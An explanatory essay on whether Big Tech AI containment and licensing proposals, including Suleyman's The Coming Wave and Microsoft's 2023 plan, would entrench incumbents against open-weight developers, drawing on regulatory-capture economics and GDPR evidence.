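# Whether Big Tech containment proposals entrench incumbents against open-source rivals

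## What containment proposals ask for and what critics say about them

In the debate over artificial intelligence, containment means keeping a powerful technology under human control, including by limiting who can build, obtain or release it. Its best-known advocate is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, later ran the start-up Inflection AI, and has led Microsoft AI since March 2024. He made the case in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. Governments could pursue containment by licensing developers, requiring tests before release, controlling chips and data centres, or restricting the publication of models.

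Critics object that such rules would protect incumbents from competitors that give their models away. Incumbents are the firms already strong in AI, including large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google and leading labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Two terms recur in the argument. Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Entrenchment is a lasting gain in an incumbent's market position because rivals find it harder to enter or grow, whether or not anyone intended it.

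### Open, closed and frontier models

The AI models at issue are large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore see who is using the model, refuse some customers and withdraw the product. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many people, including Suleyman, call such models "open source", although the strict definition also requires the code and information about the training.

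Training a model takes compute, meaning chips and the time they spend working. The amount of computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In a passage that Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar* reproduces, Suleyman and Bhaskar compare one petaFLOP, or 10¹⁵ operations, to a billion people each holding a million calculators and pressing "equals" on all of them at the same moment. By their book's count, the training computation of the best models grew from two petaFLOPs to ten billion, or 10²⁵ FLOP, in under ten years. Legislators can set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin.

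A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most frontier models have been closed, but open ones are not far behind. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) traces this pattern through 2025. Early that year, OpenAI released a closed model and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight one. Within months OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead with new closed models, and shortly afterwards DeepSeek made up most of the difference with an update to its R1 model. Suleyman had expected a longer gap, telling 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, in 2023 that open source would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. A shorter gap raises the stakes on both sides of the dispute, because dangerous abilities, if they come, reach the public sooner, and open developers are real competitors that a closed firm might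 want to get rid of.

### The argument for containment

Suleyman and Bhaskar begin by arguing that, historically, almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads everywhere. Demand drives costs down, and lower costs bring in more users. Inventors lose control of their technology as it spreads. In the chapter that Rowe (2025) reprints in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman writes that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music.

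Suleyman argues that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, make this old pattern dangerous because they share four features. They improve very fast, have uses in nearly every field, act with growing autonomy, and allow a small group to do disproportionate harm. If everyone has such tools, individuals gain powers that once belonged to states. A catastrophe would then tempt governments into mass surveillance to prevent the next one. Suleyman's "narrow path" is meant to avoid both outcomes. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* (2025) quotes him both against "complete openness" and against "overreach on control", which he calls a fast track to dystopia.

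The history of nuclear weapons does not obviously support containing AI. *The Coming Wave* uses them as its main example of a contained technology, and in the extracts at Principus it credits deliberate non-proliferation policy, helped by the weapons being extremely complex and expensive to make. AI models, by contrast, have become cheaper to run. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, and that three years later developers were getting similar performance from 1.5 or 2 billion. He added that training the smaller models still took a good deal of compute, but running them had become far cheaper. A policy modelled on nuclear weapons therefore has to control the part of AI that is still expensive, which is why such policies focus so heavily on chips.

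### The ten steps, and the ones that affect competition

The book ends with a ten-part agenda. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*, a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, goes through it in order:

1. an "Apollo program" of research on technical safety
2. audits to verify that safety measures work
3. use of chokepoints to slow development down
4. critics who help to build the technology
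5. companies that combine profit with a social purpose
6. governments that build technology themselves and set standards for it
7. international treaties
8. a professional culture committed to containment
9. a public movement in favour of it
10. coherence, so that the other measures reinforce one another

Most of these proposals have little to do with competition. The exceptions are audits, chokepoints and the licences that Suleyman and Bhaskar place under the sixth heading.

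Some of the proposed audits would be harmless. When 80,000 Hours asked Suleyman what the law should require of major labs, he put "scale audits" first, which would oblige a developer to disclose the size of its latest model. He also wanted a framework for harmful capabilities, such as coaching people in making biological weapons. In a passage at Principus, the book goes further by proposing that companies selling access to foundational AI services run "know your customer" checks like those banks use. A closed lab can check its account holders, but a developer who posts weights for download has no customers in that sense and could comply with an equivalent duty only by no longer publishing openly.

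A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls everyone downstream. Suleyman and Bhaskar want to use chokepoints to buy time, on the model of the American export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. They observe that six major companies also dominate industrial-scale cloud computing. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, a 2023 interview, extends the reasoning behind the export controls to limiting who develops the most powerful AI domestically. Microsoft, which Suleyman joined in 2024, is one of the largest cloud companies. Some of the firms that would operate a cloud chokepoint therefore also compete in building models.

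Licensing, the most direct of the proposals, forbids an activity unless a public authority has granted permission. Suleyman and Bhaskar write in the extracts at Principus that the most sophisticated systems "should be produced only by responsible certified developers". Licence holders would run risk assessments, keep records and closely monitor live deployments. Again, a closed lab can do this monitoring, but a publisher of weights mostly cannot. In the interview with Axios, Suleyman drew a comparison with aviation, crediting "an extremely strict licensing regime" for the safety of modern aircraft.

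Other parts of the book suggest that it is not a scheme to protect big companies. Suleyman and Bhaskar discuss taxes on capital and a public dividend paid out of company value, and want governments to own technology instead of renting it. Gardels, in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, reads the book as a call to check both the corporate giants and the small groups that new technology empowers. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the threats from centralised power and from the spread of power were "equally bad".

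Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the proposals naive and doubt that any nation or international body could detect and stop uncontained AI around the world. If they are right, a licence would bind only the developers who obey the law, and the public would lose some competition and get little containment in return.

### What Suleyman has said about open models

*What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI* quotes Suleyman's best-known remark on the subject, a 2023 social media post saying that "naive open source", left unchecked, would almost certainly cause catastrophe in 20 years' time. The post drew considerable anger, and later that year he told 80,000 Hours that he had meant future generations of models. He thought it was "actually good" that Meta had released Llama 2, an open-weight model, that summer, and saw no material increase in the risk of catastrophe from it. He also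 doubted that users could easily strip the safety training out of a downloaded model. He conceded that restricting open release would be "insanely hard", and accepted a critic's comparison with trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands.

The dates in these statements do not fit together well. The post put the catastrophe two decades away. In the interview, Suleyman said the danger lay in models 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of 2023, and he expected developers to be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, which would put the models he feared in training around 2026. He told Axios that AI was doing no real harm at the time, and that his industry would welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than the current frontier. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection alone would reach that size in 18 months. Anyone who took "20 years" to mean that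 open developers had plenty of time was probably misled.

He told the interviewer that the warning was "not great coming from someone like me", because he had raised a great deal of money and seemed to be reinforcing his own success. He called it "a bit of a total conflict of interest" but said he still believed he was right.

Since then the emphasis has moved from who holds a model to whether anyone can control it. In 2023 Suleyman saw runaway self-improvement as a problem about a decade away and advised people to talk to governments about misuse. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay for Microsoft AI, Suleyman (2025) uses "contain" to mean securing and controlling a system that keeps getting smarter than its makers. In the essay he worries about "crazy garage tinkerers" as well as commercial labs and governments, but he neither mentions open-weight models nor proposes restricting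 them.

His 2026 statements continue in that direction. In an interview with Herrera (2026), *Microsoft AI chief*, he called on the top labs to coordinate by disclosing to "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. According to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (1 December 2026), he wants companies to stop developing models that they cannot reliably control. That demand would restrict closed labs, including Microsoft's, at least as much as open ones.

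Suleyman came closest to discussing open release again in May, when he criticised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, in an interview with Semafor. He objected on grounds of quality, saying that a distilled model is full of "somebody else's knowledge" and that the method often leads to a dead end. The reporter, not Suleyman, concluded that open models are no real alternative to frontier ones for the most useful work. Suleyman neither repeats nor withdraws his 2023 warning about open release in any of these later statements.

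Suleyman's views are not Microsoft's policy either. He wrote the book and made his 2023 remarks while running a start-up. Microsoft published its own licensing plan that year, ten months before he joined. In February 2024, still before he joined, the company issued AI principles and its president, Brad Smith, described a "big change" towards supporting open-source developers, according to Axios' *Microsoft shifts AI focus off Sam Altman* (2024). Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which built mostly closed models, so it had a financial interest in both closed and open-source AI. The code of conduct that Suleyman unveiled in September 2026 governs how Microsoft develops its own models and places no duty on anyone else.

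### The charge against the proposals

The accusation of self-interest emerged in 2023, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and teaches at Stanford, made it most bluntly that October. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* also quotes him as saying that this fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Ng objected specifically to AI licensing, which he said would crush innovation, but said he favoured "thoughtful" regulation. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter to his readers, he urged governments not to outlaw open-source software or stifle its development.

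Other critics made similar arguments. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of heavy corporate lobbying, and warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. His employer was the leading American publisher of open weights, so he too was defending a commercial interest. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in a July 2023 essay that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the strongest models, which could make society less safe. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries counted Suleyman, the founder of Inflection, with its 22,000 Nvidia H100 training chips, among the "legal moat makers".

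Critics were still making this charge in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy built on fear-mongering and blamed it for state legislation that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic is a leading lab, but evidence about its conduct does not automatically apply to Microsoft or Google.

The charge is strongest when it allows that advocates of containment may be sincere. They ask for restrictions in anticipation of harms that, as Suleyman granted in 2023, the models of the day were not causing. The restrictions include audits, customer checks and monitoring, which a rich company with a closed model can provide and a small group publishing weights cannot. The advocates run or fund rich companies with closed models. They also have access to government. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection's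 seat at the White House, where it signed voluntary safety commitments, helped to "shape the distribution of outcomes". Even sincere people in this position could be expected to be most convinced by rules that suit them.

That argument combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that the rules would make it harder for new firms to enter and small ones to grow. How much harder depends on the cost of compliance and on where the threshold is set. A duty that applies only to the very largest training runs would not cover most start-ups.

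The claim that open developers would bear most of the burden is a separate one. A rule can raise barriers for everyone, and a high compute threshold would exempt a university group that publishes small models while covering a company of Meta's size. The claim looks most plausible where a rule requires developers to keep control of a model after release, since they give up that control when they publish the weights.

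The last claim is that incumbents promote the rules because of their effect on rivals. This claim about motive is the hardest to establish, because a company that sincerely fears open release could ask for the same licence as one that merely wants less competition, and both would profit from it. Their conduct when safety and profit conflict could tell them apart, for instance whether they still support a rule once it would bind their own models. Even a proven motive would not settle whether the rule is justified, because a self-interested advocate can be right about a danger.

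## How a safety rule can protect the firms it regulates

Economists have long known that a rule can benefit a firm even when it costs that firm money. If the rule costs one firm a little and its competitors a lot, the first firm may end up better off.

### Why a firm might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, were rare. An industry with political influence could ask the government for cash, but new firms would then enter and take a share. Limiting entry keeps the gain with existing firms. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was American road haulage, where the number of licensed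 interstate carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959 while the freight they carried grew greatly.

He also expected industries to use the state against substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. For many customers, an open-weight model is a substitute for a closed one, so this part of the theory is directly relevant to the AI dispute.

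Stigler's famous sentence claims more than his evidence supports. He tested eleven occupations to see whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, and conceded that the results were "not robust". An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now equate its theory with capture.

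Stigler was writing about whole industries, but Salop and Scheffman (1983) looked at competition within one. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, they argued that a dominant firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too and no competitor leaves the market. Predatory pricing, the older concern in competition law, requires a firm to sell at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs requires no such loss, because a rival with higher costs cuts its output at once and the dominant firm can charge more straight away. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which they say can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

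Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors who take the market price as given. The dominant firm gains if the rule pushes up the price it can charge, at its original output, by more than it pushes up its own average cost. The size of the price rise follows from the model's equation for supply and demand:

price rise = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers and rivals respond to price. If σ = ½, ε = 1 and εₛ = 2, the price rises by half of ΔMC, so the dominant firm profits if the rule raises its rivals' marginal cost by more than twice the increase in its own average cost. If customers can easily do without the product, ε is large, so the price barely rises and the strategy fails.

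Much of the cost of an AI safety rule would be fixed rather than marginal. A developer pays for a laboratory test or a compliance department once, however many customers it has. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that most theoretical work on the subject has dealt with variable costs, and they extend it to fixed ones. In the simple model above, a fixed cost helps the dominant firm only by driving rivals out or keeping new ones from entering.

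In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, observed that two very different groups supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. He claimed that attempts to win favours through regulation succeed most often when they address a widely felt public concern. In the AI version, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe and the bootleggers would be firms that sell closed models. The theory helps to explain why such laws might pass, but it is not a test of whether they are good policy.

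### Fixed costs, with and without an exemption

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. An incumbent with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of it on compliance. If half of any additional revenue is profit, the incumbent would break even if the exit of rivals brought it another $100 million in annual sales. A developer with annual revenue of $40 million could not pay out of its earnings, because the cost exceeds its revenue.

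If that one developer exited and all its customers moved to the incumbent at the same prices, the incumbent would gain $40 million in revenue and $20 million in profit, but would still be $30 million worse off. It would need three such exits to come out ahead, with all the customers moving to it rather than to its large competitors.

Open-weight rivals change this calculation, because their revenue understates the business they take from closed firms. A company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines may pay the developer nothing, but might pay a closed lab a lot if free models disappeared. Free models also hold prices down. If the incumbent could raise its prices by 0.5% without losing customers once free models were gone, that alone would bring in the $50 million.

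Firms can also cover the cost with investors' money, so a start-up with $40 million in sales and a billion dollars in funding could bear it for years. The rule would be hardest on universities, volunteer groups and small companies without rich backers.

Now suppose the law exempts developers with revenue below $100 million. The small developer pays nothing and stays in business. The incumbent still pays $50 million but gains no customers, so on these numbers it would prefer no rule.

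The exemption creates a different problem for small firms that want to grow. A developer with revenue of $99 million and the same 50% margin makes $49.5 million in profit. If its revenue rises to $101 million, it has to comply, and its profit falls to $0.5 million. It would need revenue of $199 million to make $49.5 million again. The exemption therefore protects small firms as long as they stay small, and might protect the incumbent from the ones most likely to challenge it. A charge of 0.5% of revenue would avoid this, since the small developer would pay $200,000 and the incumbent the same $50 million as before. But a proper test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon costs no less for a small developer, so someone has to pay for it or the small developer's model goes untested.

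American data on actual compliance costs show a similar pattern. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely they relate to regulation, then used wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The share was highest for firms with around 500 employees, about 47% above that of the smallest firms and 18% above that of the largest. Exemptions help to explain why the smallest firms spend a smaller share, and fixed costs help to explain why the largest firms do, since a big company can hand the work to specialists. The paper found no sign that lighter enforcement played a large part.

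That result is a reason to doubt that regulation always hurts the smallest firms most. It applies only roughly to AI, because an AI company with 500 employees may be a serious competitor at the frontier, and because the study covers only spending by existing firms and leaves out those that never opened.

An exemption can also shrink over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a compute threshold that covers only frontier models today will later cover many ordinary ones, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball prefers to regulate the leading companies themselves rather than models above a threshold. That would exempt the small developer in the example, but growing firms could still reach the point where the rules apply to them.

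### Delay, legal uncertainty and borrowed standards

A rule can also delay a firm. Stigler cites a finding that natural gas sold across American state lines was 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. Delay could hurt AI firms much more. Ball expects a given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so if a model is held for six months awaiting approval, its abilities will be worth less when it is released. In the meantime, an established company can keep selling its existing models, while a newcomer has nothing to sell.

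Whether delay favours the incumbent depends on who needs approval. If only frontier models need it, the leading labs have to wait, which gives their rivals time to catch up.

Legal uncertainty favors large firms partly because of how customers respond to it. A business that cannot tell whether its suppliers comply with a new law may keep only the well-known ones, assuming that a large company has better lawyers. A small supplier then loses the sale even if it has followed the law.

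Finally, legislators may write an incumbent's existing practice into law. In Yandle's example, thirteenth-century London weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to match the dimensions they already used.

Nobody has to be corrupt for this to happen with AI. Ball points out that regulators of a complicated technology know less than the firms they regulate and find it hard not to defer to them. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* calls the result "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". Ball includes monitoring how people use a model in his list of sensible safeguards for frontier developers. Suleyman and Bhaskar's licences would impose the same duty, which open developers mostly cannot meet. Ball nevertheless doubts that industry capture is the main danger, since technology companies have seldom lobbied for such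 moats in recent decades.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on these mechanisms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Since 25 May 2018, it has applied to companies anywhere that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Regulators can fine a company that breaks it up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They used software to open the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France and record which outside suppliers each page contacted. They did this just before the law took effect and 13 more times up to December 2018. Within a week of the law taking effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen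 by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

The large suppliers kept more of their business than the small ones. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage market share, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose by 17% overall, from 146 to 171, and by 25% in advertising. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Concentration among suppliers other than Google and Facebook fell slightly.

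By the end of the year, the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to their starting levels. A difference remained only in some categories, above all advertising, which regulators had watched most closely and where concentration was still 6.3% higher. The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided they could safely ignore the law. The number of suppliers had also been growing before the law, and the researchers had no unaffected group of websites for comparison, so they trust the one-week figures more than the later ones. Even at its peak of 171, the concentration index was typical of a market with a great many suppliers.

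After the GDPR, concentration rose both on websites with consent pop-ups and on those without them, which suggests that big suppliers gained more from the websites' own choices than from visitors refusing consent. A hospital or a bank choosing an AI model under a vague safety law might also favour a big supplier. The parallel is limited because the GDPR made it riskier to share data with outsiders, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not need to share any. A privacy rule could therefore help open models, whereas a rule about releasing weights would hurt them.

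The other well-known GDPR study reports a far larger effect, on weaker evidence. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out more than a third of the available apps and cut the rate of new app releases by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that would have attracted many users. Using a model of the market, they estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

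A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google itself removed most of the missing apps. Google had begun its first large removal of outdated and low-quality apps, and its store shrank by about 117,000 apps in one day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which the same law covered, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policy and thought the timing did not fit, but they seem to have missed this one. Their figure of a third probably greatly overstates the GDPR's effect. The fall in new apps is also hard to interpret, because Google was tightening its checks on them.

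In their survey of 650 German app developers, which does not depend on the store's numbers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Asked what made compliance hard, 85% mentioned administrative burdens and 36% said they did not know the details of the law. The answers are self-reported, and the survey could not reach developers who had left the business.

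App developers are a better comparison for small open-weight developers than for OpenAI or DeepSeek. Many individuals and small teams adapt open-weight models and publish the results, often for little or no money. If a safety law placed duties on them, some would very likely stop.

### Rules that did not favour the largest firms

Some regulation has had no visible effect of this kind. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, examined the long decline in the rate at which Americans start businesses. They used the text of federal regulations to measure how much regulation each industry faced each year, and compared this with the rates at which workplaces opened and jobs appeared and disappeared. They found that increasing regulation could not explain the decline.

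Other researchers have found fewer new firms where regulation has built up. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism* attributes the disagreement to differences in what studies measure. Studies that count new firms and jobs tend to find harm, while some that use the rates favoured in research on economic dynamism do not. These findings all concern the total volume of federal rules. A single licensing requirement for frontier AI could still block entry even if the average regulation does not.

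Stigler's own data include a rule that favoured small firms. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the government gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. AI start-ups, their investors and large companies that publish open weights can also lobby. An AI law might therefore include concessions to them, although permission to release a dangerous model is harder to divide among firms than oil quotas were.

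The GDPR also created business for newcomers. In the months after it took effect, websites' use of suppliers that help them comply with privacy law more than doubled, from a very low base. A testing requirement for AI would presumably create business for companies that test models, but this would not help a developer that cannot afford to hire them.

### Motive, effect and justification

A rule can be good even if some of its supporters are self-interested. The bootleggers' profits don't affect whether Sunday closing reduced drunkenness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's theory along these lines. The American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective is expensive, and large firms cope with it much better than small ones. The bank rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Peltzman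 argues that such rules can do net good for health or safety and still reduce competition.

A supporter's self-interest affects how far to trust their claims. If only companies that would profit from the remedy warned of a danger, a legislator would have good reason to look for evidence elsewhere and decide based on that evidence.

A rule made with sincere motives can still benefit the firms it regulates. European legislators passed a law to protect privacy, but in its first weeks Google and Facebook, which privacy regulators were already scrutinising, gained market share.

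Whether a rule is justified depends on the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, including weaker competition. Salop and Scheffman show that a standard can benefit consumers even if it raises the price, as long as it makes the product worth more to them. Their calculation covers only customers and firms, but the case for containing AI rests mostly on preventing harm to other people, such as the victims of an engineered disease. A large enough benefit to them could outweigh a loss of competition.

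It also matters whether a different rule would provide the same safety with less harm to competitors. Stigler asked this about the oil quotas, which the government defended on national security grounds. He argued that a tariff would have protected domestic supply just as well, and the treasury would have kept the money that the quotas gave to refiners. For AI, the alternative might be a public laboratory that tests small developers' models for free. But there may be no such alternative when the danger comes from publishing a model, because testing a dangerous model doesn't make it safe to publish.

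Critics of the containment proposals start from the claim that they would raise barriers to entry and growth. To test it, researchers need compliance costs by developer size. They also need entry and growth figures from before and after the rule, for both the developers it covers and similar ones it does not. Neither GDPR study had a clean comparison group. Researchers may eventually have a better one for AI if some jurisdictions pass such laws and others do not, but developers who sell everywhere will make the two groups harder to separate.

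Testing the claim that open developers bear most of the burden requires comparing open and closed developers of the same size. Many open developers are small, so a burden on small firms could easily look like a burden on open ones. Developers' responses to the rule would help distinguish the two. A company that stops publishing its weights but still sells access to its models is probably responding to a burden on openness, while one that cannot afford to comply at all will leave the market or never enter it.

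Researchers can look for evidence of motive in companies' internal documents and in their positions on particular amendments. It would be especially revealing if a company stopped supporting a licence once an amendment made it easier for small rivals to comply without weakening the safety requirements. Support from firms that stand to lose from the licence would suggest a motive other than limiting competition. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted in November 2023 that some of the industry's challengers were also asking for government intervention.

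## Licensing and approval before release

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a United States Senate subcommittee for a licensing system covering the most capable AI models. Nine days later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed the idea and published a plan to implement it. Congress never passed such a law. California and New York instead required developers to disclose information, and in June 2026 the federal government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a licensing statute.

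### Microsoft's plan of May 2023

Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, proposed different rules for different layers of the industry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought existing law could deal with most applications, such as a bank's software for deciding on mortgages. He wanted new law for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them, with a new agency in charge. The system would have worked roughly as follows:

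1. The agency decides which models are "highly capable" and so need a licence. It starts with a compute threshold, which Smith called an imperfect measure that would probably not last, and moves on to a test of what models can do. Microsoft and other leading developers help by sharing what they know.
2. A developer obtains a licence to develop or deploy such a model. It gives notice of large training runs, looks for dangerous capabilities, has its own and outside experts test the model before release, and monitors it afterwards.
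3. Anyone who operates a data centre where developers test or deploy these models obtains a separate licence, by meeting standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design.
4. The company that deals directly with customers checks who they are, at least for sensitive uses. Data centre operators might also report any use of computing power that looks like a large training run.

Smith wrote that the aim was to regulate a small number of very advanced models and leave the existing "rich ecosystem" alone. Under his proposal, companies other than Microsoft could also run licensed data centres. For AI that controls power grids and other critical infrastructure, he wrote that the licensed facility did not have to belong to a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the few companies with very large networks of data centres) "such as Microsoft". A grid operator could qualify for its own licence.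 Developers of advanced models could build their own facilities or choose among several vendors.

That would rule out a legal monopoly, but Microsoft would still have an advantage. It already ran the data centre where OpenAI trained its models, and it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI. A small developer would most likely rent from a licensed operator, which could spread the cost of compliance over many customers, so the rent might barely rise. But the developer would depend on a company that may sell competing models and might have to report the developer's training runs to the regulator.

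The data centre licence is a bigger problem for open developers. If highly capable models may run only in licensed data centres, an ordinary company cannot lawfully download one and run it on its own server. The plan would not have affected the small open models of 2023, but an open developer that reached the frontier could hardly have kept publishing its weights.

Microsoft held to this position that September. In Senate testimony, which the company published as *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Smith supported a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing under an independent oversight body. He also repeated that developers of highly capable models should have to use licensed cloud infrastructure.

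### A case for licensing that warned about incumbents

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fuller argument for the policy. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, although not every author endorsed every claim. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is out, and that capabilities spread fast. Early in 2023, for instance, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMa, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A regulator that can only punish developers afterwards would often act too late.

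The paper distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles the approval of a new medicine. The paper expresses doubt that this would be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally first. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins.

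They were more cautious than Microsoft about when to start licensing. They thought it was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate, and that applying it to 2023 models could have been excessive. Their case also assumed that frontier models would keep needing large resources. If millions of people could build one, they thought governments might do better to regulate how people use AI and to strengthen society's defences.

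Anderljung and colleagues made much of the critics' case in the paper itself. They warned that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold the licences. They also warned of regulatory capture, since an agency that depends on those companies for its expertise may drift towards their views. They wrote that even an expert agency can increase the power of incumbents, and that whoever designs the rules should actively combat this. They suggested subsidies to help small developers comply, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated.

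Microsoft's plan offered university and nonprofit researchers more access to computing power, which helps people study AI but not necessarily compete in selling it. It also gave the leading developers a part in setting the threshold above which a model needs a licence, the kind of dependence on developers that worried Anderljung and colleagues. This may be unavoidable, since few other people know enough about frontier models, but it is a good reason to have people with no stake in the outcome check the threshold.

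### What each kind of rule costs a newcomer

A development licence stops a newcomer earlier than the other possible rules. The firm has to satisfy the regulator before it trains a frontier model, and perhaps before it can raise the money, because investors may wait to see whether it gets the licence. A new firm also lacks the years of security practice that a leading lab can point to. If the regulator licenses firms rather than individual models, the leading lab goes through the process once and can then release as many models as it likes.

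Pre-release approval comes after the developer has paid for training but before the model has earned anything. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month on staff and computing. A three-month wait costs it $60 million, even if the test is free and the model passes. The leading labs would also wait, and more often, since they release more models. The effect would depend largely on how fast the agency works and whether it exempts minor updates from retesting.

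Disclosure duties do not delay a model's release. The developer publishes certain documents when it releases the model and may have to pay a fine if they are late or misleading, but the product stays on the market. The main burden is staff time, which is harder for a small firm to spare than for a large one, though it would rarely decide whether the firm survives.

Licensing and approval rules also let an official refuse permission. A closed lab can answer an objection by offering to limit who uses the model or to monitor more closely how they use it. An open developer has less to offer because it will not control copies of the model after release.

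Disclosure requirements can lead to stricter rules over time. Once developers have to publish safety plans, legislators can prescribe what the plans must contain, and an agency can later judge whether a plan is good enough.

### The thresholds in California, New York and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a disclosure law in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the figure Suleyman and Bhaskar gave for the best models of 2023. These developers must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses, restrictions and similar facts. They must also notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

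A developer faces heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. For each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

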